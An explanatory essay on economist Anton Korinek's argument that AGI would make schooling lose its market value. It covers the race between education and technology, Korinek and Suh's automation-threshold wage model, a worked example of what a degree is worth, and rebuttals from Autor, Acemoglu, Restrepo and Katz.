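# Anton Korinek's argument that AGI would erode the economic value of education

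## Education as the usual answer to new technology, and why Korinek thinks AGI ends it

Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who studies what advanced AI would do to wages, growth and public policy. He argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to perform all the cognitive tasks that humans can, would take away most of the market value of the skills people acquire at school and university. If he is right, governments could no longer rely on better education, their long-standing remedy when new machines put people out of work. His claim is conditional on AGI arriving, and he also assumes that robots able to do any physical job would follow soon afterwards.

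Readers may also want to weigh Korinek's job at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, where he works while on leave from his professorship. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) describes him as heading its research on transformative AI. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that when AI companies hired several well-known economists in 2026, including Korinek, some observers worried that corporate backing can distort how researchers work and what solutions they propose. His main statements about education date from 2023 and 2024, before he took the job.

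### The race between education and technology

*Human capital* is economists' term for the skills and knowledge that raise what a worker can produce and earn. They call it capital because a student gives up wages and pays fees now in the hope of earning more later, much as a firm buys equipment. One measure of the payoff is the return to schooling, the percentage by which one more year of schooling raises pay. Another is the skill premium, the pay gap between more and less educated workers, which in the United States usually means the gap between people with and without a college degree.

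In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the skill premium as the outcome of a race between education and technology. Schools and universities determine how many skilled workers there are, and technology determines how many of them employers want. When demand grows faster than supply, the premium rises and inequality rises with it. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy applied this idea to American wage data in 1992 and found that the supply of educated workers had grown, but the demand for them had grown faster.

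The model behind this is small enough to write down. As set out by Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, it has two kinds of workers, skilled and unskilled, who do different tasks and can partly replace each other. If employers pay each kind of worker what an extra hour of that work adds to output, the premium comes out as:

ln(skilled wage / unskilled wage) = ln(α / (1 − α)) + ρ ln(a / b) − (1/σ) ln(S / U)

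Here S and U are the amounts of skilled and unskilled labor, a and b measure how productive technology makes each of them, and α reflects the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other, and ρ equals 1 − 1/σ. Technology affects the first two terms, while education policy affects the last. If σ were 2, a 10 percent rise in the number of graduates relative to everyone else would lower their relative wage by nearly 5 percent.

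The supply of educated workers has sometimes grown faster than the demand created by new technology. According to Katz, the spread of American high schools from about 1910 helped reduce the pay advantage of high school graduates over the next half century. Average schooling by age 30 rose from 7.3 years for Americans born in 1876 to 13.2 for those born in 1951, but by little more than a year over the next four decades of births. Computers kept raising the demand for graduates during that slowdown. The pay advantage of college graduates rose from 1980 until about 2015 and has been flat since.

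Korinek summarizes the century as one in which demand for skill grew faster than the supply of educated workers, which leaves out the decades when supply grew faster. But he has the policy lesson right. If a shortage of graduates causes inequality, producing more graduates reduces inequality and raises output, and few policies promise both. Economists therefore advised Americans to get more education, and those who did "reaped the rewards", as Korinek (2023) told the US Senate in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*. He added that all of this "may now be changing."

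Katz also thinks the framework needs modifying, partly because AI can learn and may automate non-routine work that ordinary software could not, but Korinek goes much further.

### From scarce labor to obsolete skills

Every worker in the race model is human. Technology can favor graduates or everyone else, but it cannot make both groups compete with the same machine. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024), written for a conference of economic policymakers, presents the full argument, which starts by adding such a machine to the model.

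He divides economic history by which input was scarce. Before industry, output depended on land and labor, Y = A F(T, L), where A stands for technology and T for land. Land was fixed and people multiplied until their wages just kept them alive. In the industrial age output came to depend on capital and labor, Y = A F(K, L). People could build more capital but could not quickly produce more workers, so labor became the bottleneck, and pay in advanced countries rose about twentyfold. With AGI and capable robots the formula becomes:

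Y = A F(K, L + M)

M is the new kind of machine, meaning computing power and robots that do human work. The argument depends on the plus sign, which means that machine labor replaces human labor one for one, so an hour of human work can earn only what the equivalent machine time earns. Firms can keep adding machines, which lowers the value of both. Korinek made the same point in his Senate statement, saying that if AI can do all cognitive work more cheaply, the pay of cognitive workers tends toward what the AI costs to run.

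That argument is about wages in general. L + M counts all workers together, so it doesn't distinguish educated workers from others. Korinek's case about education relies instead on the definition of AGI. Employers pay graduates for critical thinking, complex problem-solving and creativity, and AGI by definition does all of these at least as well as people do, so these skills would no longer be scarce. Korinek calls this the "obsolescence of human capital", and he sees its beginning in experiments where AI tools helped less skilled workers most.

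Economists have two stock answers to predictions like this. One is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specializing and trading. Korinek agrees that people would still gain from trade with machines but points out that the principle doesn't guarantee any particular wage. Horses still have a comparative advantage in something, but the combustion engine ruined their economic value. The other answer is that the economy has always created new jobs to replace those that machines took over. He replies in the Senate statement that every new job recombines abilities humans already have, so a machine with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

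This second reply matters most for schooling. The advice to get more education has always assumed that people could learn some next set of skills that machines lacked. If we accept the definition of AGI, it is hard to see what those skills would be. To replace workers, however, a capable machine also has to be cheaper than they are, as Korinek says, and customers have to accept it.

Korinek expects universities to feel the effect more than schools, because basic education serves broader social purposes and higher education grew on the promise that a degree leads to prosperity. Demand for degrees would fall with their financial return. A degree from a well-regarded university also signals to employers that its holder is likely to be a good worker, whatever the holder learned there. Korinek thinks this signal would lose economic value too, though the degree might still confer status. AI tutors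 would compete with universities on price and flexibility, and universities would struggle to respond because they have given tenure to experts in subjects that may no longer matter to employers.

He has since become more direct about the timing. On the Center for AI Policy Podcast in late 2024, he discussed students who doubt that a degree is worth the years because, by the time they finish, AI might be able to do everything they have learned. "I can't contradict them with conviction," he said. In an April 2025 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reported by UVA Darden, his university's business school, he said that AGI had in some sense already arrived, subject to limits on how much information a model can handle at once. He added that graduates would not necessarily earn today's skill premium, which would probably reduce demand for education and for professors.

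Korinek's argument is a forecast, and he told Cole in 2026 that AI was not yet visible in the economy "from big macro perspectives." That September, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), he said the next year or two would show how fast AI capabilities and adoption were growing.

### What education would still be for

Korinek thinks the most useful thing to teach until AGI arrives is AI literacy, the ability to work effectively with AI systems. It includes knowing what they get wrong and when a decision still needs human judgment. He does not expect the advantage it gives to last long. In the San Francisco talk, he recommended mastering AI tools "for the next year or two" but said "all bets are off" after that.

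After AGI, education would raise people's pay mainly by preparing them for jobs that people still want a human to do. Korinek lists eight reasons such jobs would exist. He expects four of these reasons to fade as technology and habits change, and four to last longer because they rest on human nature, values or social structures.

| How long | Reason for employing a human | What he has in mind |
|---|---|---|
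| Temporary | Production and diffusion lags | Firms need time to build and install enough machines; government would be slower than consulting or car manufacturing |
| Temporary | Implicit knowledge | Machines need practice to acquire know-how that nobody has written down, as in restoring antique clocks |
| Temporary | Trust and perceived human superiority | Clients want a doctor or lawyer, even one who merely passes on the AI's advice |
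| Temporary | Laws and regulation | The law requires judges, lawmakers and company officers to be natural persons |
| Lasting | Authentic human connection | Therapy and childcare |
| Lasting | Human identity | Sport and ballet, where spectators care that a person is doing it |
| Lasting | Religion | Rites that believers want a human to perform |
| Lasting | AI alignment | People judging whether AI systems behave in line with human values |

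In JVI's October 2024 slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek called the second group "long-term niches", but in the paper he expects AI to make inroads even there. For example, a parent who insists on a human childminder would be turning down a machine that keeps getting better.

He gives no estimate of how many people these jobs could employ. When the podcast's host asked, he answered that the number depends on the pay, and that plenty of jobs at a dollar an hour would satisfy nobody. He had already told the Senate that such demand might well be too small to keep wages at their current level. Several of these jobs also pay people for being human, which doesn't require schooling. Training would still matter, since a patient who wants a human therapist presumably wants a good one, but that is a much narrower case for education than the one based on Tinbergen's race.

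Korinek expects education to keep its civic value. Citizens would need to understand what AI is doing to their society and take part in decisions about it, and schools and universities would still socialize young people and pass on knowledge and culture. These are good reasons to fund education, though they would not raise anyone's wages.

### Income that does not depend on work

If most people can no longer live on what they earn, and more schooling will not change that, they need another source of income. Korinek applied this argument to only two of the three scenarios he gave the Senate in 2023: AI develops like earlier technologies, AGI comes in 20 years, or AGI comes within five. He gave each at least a 10 percent probability. In the first, education keeps its usual role, though trade skills may become more valuable relative to cognitive ones. In the other two, he expected "mass impoverishment"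 unless governments reformed their economic institutions.

Korinek proposed a "seed UBI", a nominal universal basic income (UBI) paid regularly to everyone regardless of work. It is meant to put the payment system in place so that payments can grow automatically if one of the AGI scenarios comes about. He did not ask for a large UBI because the existing safety net directs help to those who need it at lower cost. Building such a system takes time, and in the podcast he recalled that the American pandemic relief program sent checks to dead people.

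In the 2024 paper, Korinek argues more generally that pensions, unemployment benefits and, in many countries, health coverage depend on having worked, so they fail when work is no longer available. But AGI would also make output grow much faster, and a "small sliver" of the increase would be enough to compensate the workers whose wages fell. This would work only if the growth arrives and governments can tax it, which is why Korinek also wants to shift taxes from labor to other bases such as capital. He is much less hopeful about sharing the gains between countries, because no institution redistributes income across borders on that scale.

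In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Megan Juelfs also ask whether people should go on working at all. They imagine a utilitarian planner who assigns work and income to maximize total well-being. As machines produce more and labor is worth less, this planner phases out work, starting with people who have low productivity and little satisfaction in their jobs, because society loses little output when they stop and they gain the most from leisure. Many welfare systems instead push these people into work. The planner would still encourage work where it brings benefits that workers ignore or undervalue, such as social connections or political stability, though in the long run there may be better ways to provide those.

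Korinek said on the podcast that he would rather people think of this future as retirement than as unemployment, because retirees are on average happier than they were when they worked, and nobody thinks they have failed.

### What he says about retraining

Retraining means teaching adults, usually those who have lost their jobs, the skills for a different one. It is the most popular policy response to job losses from AI, according to Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs*. Korinek has not dismissed retraining, but his discussion of education in the 2024 paper covers schools and universities and does not mention retraining programs. His Senate statement does not mention them either, even though its subject was preparing the workforce. In it, he recommended a commission to study AI scenarios and a plan for reforming the safety net and the tax code.

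He addressed the subject most directly on the podcast, where he was asked how the government could help workers change jobs. He named AI literacy as perhaps the most useful measure in the short term, and agreed that public programs can help "at the margin" by providing the right training and some money to people who have to move. He thought call center workers would either learn to work with AI in other roles or go into manual jobs, though manual jobs might stop being an option once robots caught up.

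A more recent model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the outcome depends on robots. It runs only to 2030 and leaves out rapid progress in robotics. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then. Pay in cognitive occupations is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other occupations is 34 percent higher. A software engineer who became an electrician would do well in that economy, although the model assumes that such moves are hard. Korinek and colleagues count worker retraining among the reasonable policy options, along with new forms of insurance and income support.

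Anthropic, Korinek's employer, judges retraining more harshly than he does. Its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) warns that if AI becomes a general substitute for human labor, retraining, job matching and help with moving "may fail" to keep the economy at full employment, though it still supports training grants while disruption is mild. A similar conclusion follows from Korinek's premises. If machines can do every new job as well as people can, the only jobs left to retrain for are those that customers, laws or religions require a human to do. But Korinek does not draw this conclusion himself in the paper, the Senate statement or the podcast.

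## What the Korinek and Suh model implies for wages and schooling

Korinek's formula for the AGI economy, which adds people and machines together as L + M, applies once machines can do all the work. He and the economist Donghyun Suh modeled the years before that, when machines can do only some of it, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They find that wages can rise through most of the transition and then lose most of their value in a short stretch near the end. The size and speed of the fall depend on numbers that nobody knows yet.

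### Tasks, machines and the threshold

The model treats all work as a collection of very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides, grading problem sets and reading students' facial expressions. Korinek and Suh rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to do them. The automation index marks the most complex task that machines can do at a given time, and Φ is the share of all tasks that lie below it. The index grows exponentially, as computing power has.

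A unit of capital and a unit of labor do tasks below the index equally well, but only people can do tasks above it. The tasks are complements, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is less than 1. Doing more of one task does little to make up for a lack of another, so the scarcest task limits total output.

As long as labor is scarce, firms use machines for every automated task and save their workers for the rest. Each automated task then gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) units of labor. Automation spreads the machines more thinly and crowds the workers into fewer tasks. The two amounts become equal when

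Φ = K / (K + L)

Before that point a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Output and the wage are:

Y = A [K^((σ−1)/σ) Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = A^((σ−1)/σ) (Y/L)^(1/σ) (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)

Beyond that point there are too few human-only tasks to keep everyone busy, so some people work at tasks machines can also do. Output becomes Y = A(K + L), and the wage and the return on a unit of capital both equal A, the level of technology.

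In one of the paper's examples there are ten units of capital for each unit of labor, and σ is 0.2, so the tasks are strong complements. With A set to 1, the formulas give these values:

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Return per unit of capital | Labor share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 0.07 | 91% |
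| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 0.13 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 14% |
| 10/11 (91%) or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Workers get nearly all the gains at first, because machines make the economy richer while people remain the bottleneck. Then the wage falls by 85 percent as automation rises from 82 to 91 percent. Workers end up with the wage they had before machines, in an economy that produces eleven times as much. The last rise, from 90 to 91 percent, adds almost nothing to output but cuts the wage by more than a third.

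If this is roughly right, rising wages are little evidence for or against Korinek's forecast, since wages would be near their peak just before the fall. But the size of the fall depends heavily on the model's inputs. In the paper's other example, with equal amounts of capital and labor and σ at 0.5, the threshold is at 50 percent and the wage drops by only about a third from its peak. Korinek described the steep version as "one specific simulation" in a lecture published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*. In the same lecture, he put purely cognitive work at only 10 to 20 percent of the economy. Automating that work alone would not be enough to reach a threshold above 80 percent, so the steep fall also requires machines that do physical work.

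### The race between automation and capital

When people save and build more machines, the threshold K/(K + L) rises, and automation has to go further before labor stops being scarce. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to how fast capital accumulates.

Whether the race between automation and investment ends depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. Suppose there is no limit, so some work always remains for people, but their share of tasks shrinks at a steady rate. With the paper's parameter values, wages keep growing as long as that rate is below 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest at 9 percent. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages grow more slowly than output. Above 18 percent, automation outpaces investment and the wage falls to A.

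Korinek and Suh also consider the opposite case, in which the human brain's finite computing capacity limits how complex human tasks can be. Machines can then perform every human task by some definite date, and the wage falls to A no matter how much people save.

Two versions of the abstract, both from March 2024, give different conditions under which wages may rise forever. In one, the condition is that the distribution of tasks has a "sufficiently thick infinite tail", meaning enough very complex work. In Korinek and Suh's abstract for the National Bureau of Economic Research, it is that automation "proceeds sufficiently slowly". A Marginal Revolution blog post, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), quoted the second wording that same month, so it isn't a later change of mind. The two conditions are also much the same in the model, where the rate of automation is the growth rate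 of the automation index multiplied by the thinness of the tail.

The paper simulates four scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent a year, and output and wages both grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. The two AGI scenarios are based on a May 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. In the 20-year version, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete. In the 5-year version, they collapse after about three years. Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. The parameters imply that wages start at about 1.40 and end at 0.5, a loss of 64 percent.

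The fourth scenario starts with a burst of automation but leaves a long tail of tasks that machines cannot do, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse as in the 5-year scenario, then start to recover around year 9, once investment has made labor scarce again. For someone choosing a career, this differs greatly from a permanent collapse, although the first few years would look much the same.

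### What could raise wages again, or keep them up

The wage stays at A because the main model holds technology constant. In one extension, machines also do research, so A grows, and with enough automation it grows faster and faster. Labor's share of income still shrinks, but wages rise without limit. Korinek and Suh think AI probably would speed up research, but they expect something in fixed supply, such as minerals or energy, would eventually hold growth back.

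A fixed input makes workers worse off because it limits how much capital is worth building. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever without the fixed input. When it receives 10 percent of output, wages peak after about ten years and labor stops being scarce after 25. The paper has no model that combines automated research with fixed inputs, so it doesn't show which effect would be larger.

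Governments could also slow automation. In the 20-year AGI scenario, a government that wants the fastest wage growth does nothing until year 14 and then holds automation below what technology allows. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. Lost output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything the economy could have produced. Jobs that society reserves for people, such as judge and priest, protect wages in the same way if there are enough of them. These "nostalgic jobs" overlap with Korinek's list of remaining human work, but Korinek and Suh don't estimate how many would be needed.

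### What happens to human capital

The model does not include schooling. In the main version, all workers are identical. An extension gives each worker a skill level, J, the most complex task the worker can do, but J is set outside the model and no one can raise it by studying. Once the automation index passes a worker's J, that worker earns only what a machine earns, which Korinek and Suh set at A. The others keep the higher wage. If a few people have very high skill levels, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while everyone else's wage falls to A.

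The model ranks tasks by how hard they are for machines. Children spend years at school learning arithmetic, yet a basic computer does a sum in a single operation. People see without effort or schooling, but vision takes a machine a great deal of computation. More schooling therefore need not mean a higher J, and a graduate's work may be easier to automate than that of someone who left school at 16.

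The paper discusses human capital in one short passage. A worker with human capital H supplies H units of labor, so a worker with twice as much human capital produces twice as much in the same time. Korinek and Suh write that when automation passes the worker's skill level, this human capital is "fully devalued", and workers who had more of it lose more.

Korinek and Suh's own equations don't give that result. A worker's pay is wH before automation reaches them and AH afterwards. In the example above, when machines do 80 percent of tasks, two workers with H of 1 and 2 earn 6.6 and 13.2. Once labor has lost its scarcity, they earn 1 and 2. The gap between them shrinks from 6.6 to 1, but the second worker still earns twice as much as the first. If schooling is what doubled H, the return to schooling, measured as usual as a percentage of pay, does not change, because losing the scarcity premium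 cuts everyone's pay by the same proportion.

Human capital loses all its value only under the further assumption that, once machines can do a worker's tasks, H no longer makes that worker more productive than anyone else. This assumption fits some kinds of human capital better than others. If patients only need someone to pass on an AI's diagnosis, a doctor's medical knowledge adds nothing. But the paper mentions two economists who can write equally complex papers, one twice as fast as the other. If both have to compete with machines, the faster one should still be worth twice as much as the slower one.

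A later model, *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), includes an assumption of this kind. In the model, AI supplies codified knowledge, roughly the kind that people can write down and teach, which directly replaces the codified knowledge that workers bring. The percentage return to schooling then falls as AI improves. Suppose a schooled worker brings 2 units of knowledge, an unschooled worker brings 1, and AI adds 8 to each. The ratio of their knowledge, including what AI adds, falls from 2 to about 1.1, and both may still earn more than before. Schooling can therefore lose much of its payoff without AGI or a collapse in wages.

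The return to schooling could also rise for a while. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) models the return as falling if tasks can easily replace one another and AI is good at the tasks where education used to raise earnings, and as rising if tasks are complements, because human skill becomes the bottleneck. Korinek and Suh assume that tasks are complements, so by that model's logic the return to schooling would rise for as long as people remain scarce.

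### Would a degree still pay?

The paper does not model schooling decisions, so the following example is an illustration, not Korinek's calculation. In it, a degree costs $160,000, including the earnings a student gives up, and adds $20,000 a year to pay after graduation. At an interest rate r, n years of that premium are worth 20,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r on the day the student graduates. For simplicity, the whole cost also falls on that day.

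| What happens to the $20,000 premium | Interest rate | Value at graduation |
|---|---|---|
| It lasts 40 years | 4% | $396,000 |
| It lasts 5 years, then disappears | 4% | $89,000 |
| Even odds of 5 years or 40 | 4% | $242,000 |
| It lasts 5 years, then falls by 64% for 35 years | 4% | $198,000 |
| It lasts 40 years | 8.3% | $231,000 |
| It lasts 40 years | 40% | $50,000 |

At 4 percent interest, the degree breaks even if the premium lasts about ten years. A student who sees an even chance of the premium lasting five years or a full 40 should still enroll, at least if the average outcome is a good enough guide, because the chance of 40 years only has to be above about 23 percent. But the student has to finish college first, and in the 5-year AGI scenario, wages collapse before someone who starts a four-year degree today graduates. In the 20-year scenario, that student would have roughly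 ten good years, which is close to breaking even.

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether human capital becomes worthless or falls in value along with all other labor. The degree loses money under the first assumption but pays off under the second, so the result here depends on which one "fully devalued" means, and that is not stated.

Interest rates matter just as much. After full automation in the paper's simulations, a unit of capital earns 40 percent a year (A minus depreciation, or 0.5 − 0.1). Someone with $160,000 could buy machines and earn $64,000 a year, so spending that money on a degree would be a poor investment even if it raised wages by $20,000 a year for life. Few people would accept 40 percent as a forecast, though. If a fixed input limits growth, the net return in the same paper goes back to 4 percent, but wages then fall as well. In the extreme scenario of the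 2026 model by Korinek and colleagues, capital earns 8.3 percent in 2030, compared with 6.5 percent without AI. At that rate, a lasting wage premium would still easily cover the cost of the degree. They add that their model does not yet link the return on capital to economic growth, and that doing so could raise the return substantially.

People may keep studying even if the return for the typical student falls. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) models people who decide how much to spend on schooling before they know how well they will do. As technology approaches its limit in the model, a few winners earn so much that heavy spending maximizes expected income, yet more than half of people end up worse off than if they had spent nothing. This is close to the superstar case in Korinek and Suh, with a schooling decision added. Korinek expects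 demand for degrees to fall along with their financial return, but in a superstar economy the average return could stay high while most graduates lost money.

The cost of a degree would also fall, because part of it is the pay that students give up, although tuition need not fall with wages. Suppose $100,000 of the $160,000 cost is lost earnings and $60,000 is tuition. For someone who enrolls after wages have dropped by 64 percent, the lost earnings are about $36,000 and the total cost is about $96,000. If human capital keeps its relative value, the premium is about $7,100 a year, which over 40 years at 4 percent interest is worth $141,000. The degree would still be worth more than it costs, mostly because the student gives up much less pay while studying.

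## Why labor economists expect human skills to keep some value

The financial return on a degree after AGI would depend largely on whether human capital keeps its relative value. Most of the labor economists discussed here expect skills to keep some value, though they disagree about why and for how long. David Autor of MIT has debated Korinek in public, and Pascual Restrepo of Yale cites Korinek's work with Suh. The others respond only to the general idea that machines will make human skill worthless.

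### New work for people

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made the best-known counterargument in *The Race between Man and Machine* in 2018, six years before Korinek's paper on education. In their model, some innovations move tasks from people to machines, while others create new tasks that people do better. Automation makes labor cheaper, which gives inventors a reason to create new tasks for workers, so the two kinds of innovation can stay in balance.

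Historical evidence supports this expectation. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) report that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They argue that new work raises pay because it requires expertise that few people have yet. They reject the belief that there is only a limited amount of new expertise to master, which they call the "lump of expertise fallacy".

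Korinek and Suh answer Acemoglu, Restrepo and Autor by name. They argue, as Korinek did to the Senate, that new jobs only recombine what people can already do. Their example is prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading and judging the result, and perhaps trying again. People did all of these things before generative AI existed.

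This answer holds almost by definition after AGI. Even in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, machines take over every task if capital is cheap enough relative to labor. The answer is weaker before AGI, because a new industry can recombine old tasks but need them in different proportions. If it needs more of the tasks that machines can't do yet, the human share of work shrinks more slowly, which can keep wages growing. Korinek and Suh miss this possibility because they keep the mix of tasks fixed.

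Companies' choices about which AI tools to build may also affect whether enough new work appears. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) imagine different AI tools for aircraft mechanics. One guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through the job, so training no longer matters. Another suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then handle harder problems. They think AI will more often work better as this kind of assistant than as a replacement, because only a replacement has to be nearly flawless. But they also expect AI to automate many core roles in coding, translation and medical diagnosis, and they think companies underinvest in tools that make workers' skills more valuable.

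The reliability argument gets weaker as AI improves. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that in March 2026, expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as equal to or better than a human professional's in 83 percent of comparisons on a set of 220 work tasks. The model still makes mistakes, as human professionals do.

When the Wall Street Journal asked 16 economists about AI, Acemoglu and Restrepo were among the five who predicted a net loss of jobs, according to Chandar's *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*. Autor is more hopeful. In a New York Times conversation summarized by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he told Korinek that people now work in industries that once did not exist, such as cars, airplanes and telecommunications. Korinek replied that new technologies had raised employment and wages in the past, but that "we cannot be sure" they will do so again. That is a fair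 reason for doubt, but it is not evidence that the pattern will break.

### What machines would pay for human work

Comparative advantage could protect a bookkeeper. Suppose an AI system could do an hour of bookkeeping, but the same computing power would earn $50 designing drugs. The system's owner would rather pay a human bookkeeper $40 and use the system to design drugs. As long as computing power is scarce, people get the work they can do for less than the computing power would earn elsewhere.

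Korinek used his comparison with horses to answer a version of this argument that he attributes to Smith (2024). He argues that the terms of the trade can worsen for workers. If companies build data centers until that computing power earns only $2, nobody will pay the bookkeeper more than $2. He is right, so the wage depends on what computing power is worth once it is abundant.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out. He calls Korinek and Suh's paper complementary to his own, and he builds on the same earlier task models. He assumes that AGI makes it possible to do any work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing. He then divides work into two kinds:

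- **Bottleneck work** is work the economy needs more of in order to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science.
- **Supplementary work** is work that can stay at a fixed level without holding growth back. Possible examples are crafts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

If only people could do bottleneck work, their fixed number would limit everything else, so machines eventually do it. People may keep working alongside them, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it isn't worth the compute.

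The wage of a worker with skill s then settles at:

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

CEU(s), or compute-equivalent units, is the compute a machine needs to match that worker in the most compute-intensive task they can do. A is the output that one more unit of compute produces. People whose best work is supplementary and still done by humans earn less than this formula gives, because at a higher wage automating their work would be profitable.

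In Restrepo's model, unlike in the bookkeeping example, A does not fall toward zero. Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, output grows in proportion to compute, so an extra unit of compute keeps its value. Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. A representative group of workers could produce as much as before in a zone without AGI, and if that were more than they earn outside it, a competitive economy would already have moved them there.

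Labor's share of income still goes to zero, even if people earn as much as before, because compute keeps growing and the value of human work doesn't. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all the world's computers might one day perform 10^54.

This result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, although it sounds much better for workers. Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no compute, unlike today's. His proof also requires that nothing except compute and human skill is scarce. If the workers in the zone also need land, energy or ordinary machines, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Horses had this problem, since they needed pasture that people could use for something else. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model start out with capital that makes them more productive, and full automation makes that capital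 more expensive to use, so their wage falls to what they would earn with no machines.

Restrepo disagrees more clearly with Korinek about skill. He writes that AGI "does not render human skills obsolete; it revalues them." If a surgeon's work takes ten times as much compute as a cashier's, and machines do both kinds of work, the surgeon earns ten times as much. Schooling would therefore still raise earnings if it prepared people for work that takes a lot of compute. But graduates would not necessarily do such work, so a plumber might outearn an accountant.

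Workers would also lose any extra pay they earned because machines couldn't yet do their work. If compute is the limiting factor, this happens gradually and total wages rise throughout. If better algorithms are the limiting factor, pay can drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that a skill covers. A student could finish an expensive degree just before the drop. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, wants policies that help workers share this risk.

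### More expertise from less training

In their work on the years before AGI, Autor and Neil Thompson explain why automation sometimes raises the pay of the workers it affects. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their employment fell 32 percent. Over the same period, inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their employment grew 175 percent.

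Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic, leaving harder problems that fewer people could solve. Scanners and inventory systems did the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving work that almost anyone could do. Across 303 occupations, wages rose 18 percent when the expertise required rose by one standard deviation. Autor and Thompson measured expertise by how specialized the vocabulary in the task descriptions was, and this measure predicted pay even among occupations with similar levels of education.

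AI could have both effects within one profession. Autor and Thompson expect it to take over routine coding from senior software engineers, who can then spend more time on design. But routine coding is the most expert work many junior engineers do, so their pay would fall. In medicine, AI diagnosis could lower doctors' pay and raise nurse practitioners' pay, if the law lets nurse practitioners do more.

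This is better news for workers with some training than for universities. Autor said on the podcast 3 Takeaways that better tools would let more people do expert work "without as many years in school." He has also said that jobs requiring training beyond high school could benefit in the best version of an AI economy (Daniel, 2026, *The jobs AI can't do*).

Korinek also cites Autor's earlier work, but he reads it as an early sign that skills are losing their value. Both readings can be right for now. If a nurse can do part of a doctor's job, the nurse may earn more while the doctor's extra years of study pay less. The two readings differ on whether the nurse will still be needed later. Autor and Thompson admit that partnerships between people and machines can be brief. In chess, teams of a human and a computer beat either alone only until the computers improved.

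They are closer to Korinek on AGI itself than their optimism about new work suggests. They are "highly confident" that most adults will have jobs in 2030 that are not fundamentally different from today's, but less certain about 2040 and 2050. In one of their two scenarios, human labor has lost all its scarcity value.

*The AI Expertise Paradox*, a response to Autor in Issues in Science and Technology, warns that if AI does the work beginners learn from, it could cut off the supply of people with deep judgment. Autor and Thompson expect apprenticeships, simulators and formal education to replace some of the lost experience. Some kinds of schooling could then become more valuable, because students would have to pay for practice that employers used to provide.

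### Education in the race with AI

At the 2025 Jackson Hole symposium, a yearly meeting of central bankers, Katz tested the framework that Korinek thinks AGI would end, though he wasn't replying to Korinek. He found that it still explains a good deal. In his slides, he attributes about three quarters of the change in the college premium's path after 1980 to slower growth in the supply of graduates, and the rest to faster growth in demand. He also cites an estimate that education accounts for 45 percent of the growth in world income per person since 1980, an argument for schooling that doesn't depend on inequality.

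The framework has worked less well recently. Rising returns to education explain 75 percent of the growth in American wage inequality from 1980 to 2000 but only 33 percent from 2000 to 2023. Katz's model also predicts a higher college premium in the 2020s than he observes. In the slides, he lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons, each with a question mark. The premium stopped rising well before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. The Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium* points to weaker demand for graduates as employers became better able to replace them with other workers. According to a newer estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), the premium has been falling since 2022.

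Katz asks which kinds of expertise AI will erode, which it will enhance and which it will create demand for. He leaves the answer open but notes that earlier technologies did all three. Factories destroyed the value of artisans' skills and created jobs for high school graduates. Computers then replaced much routine clerical work and raised demand for people with degrees.

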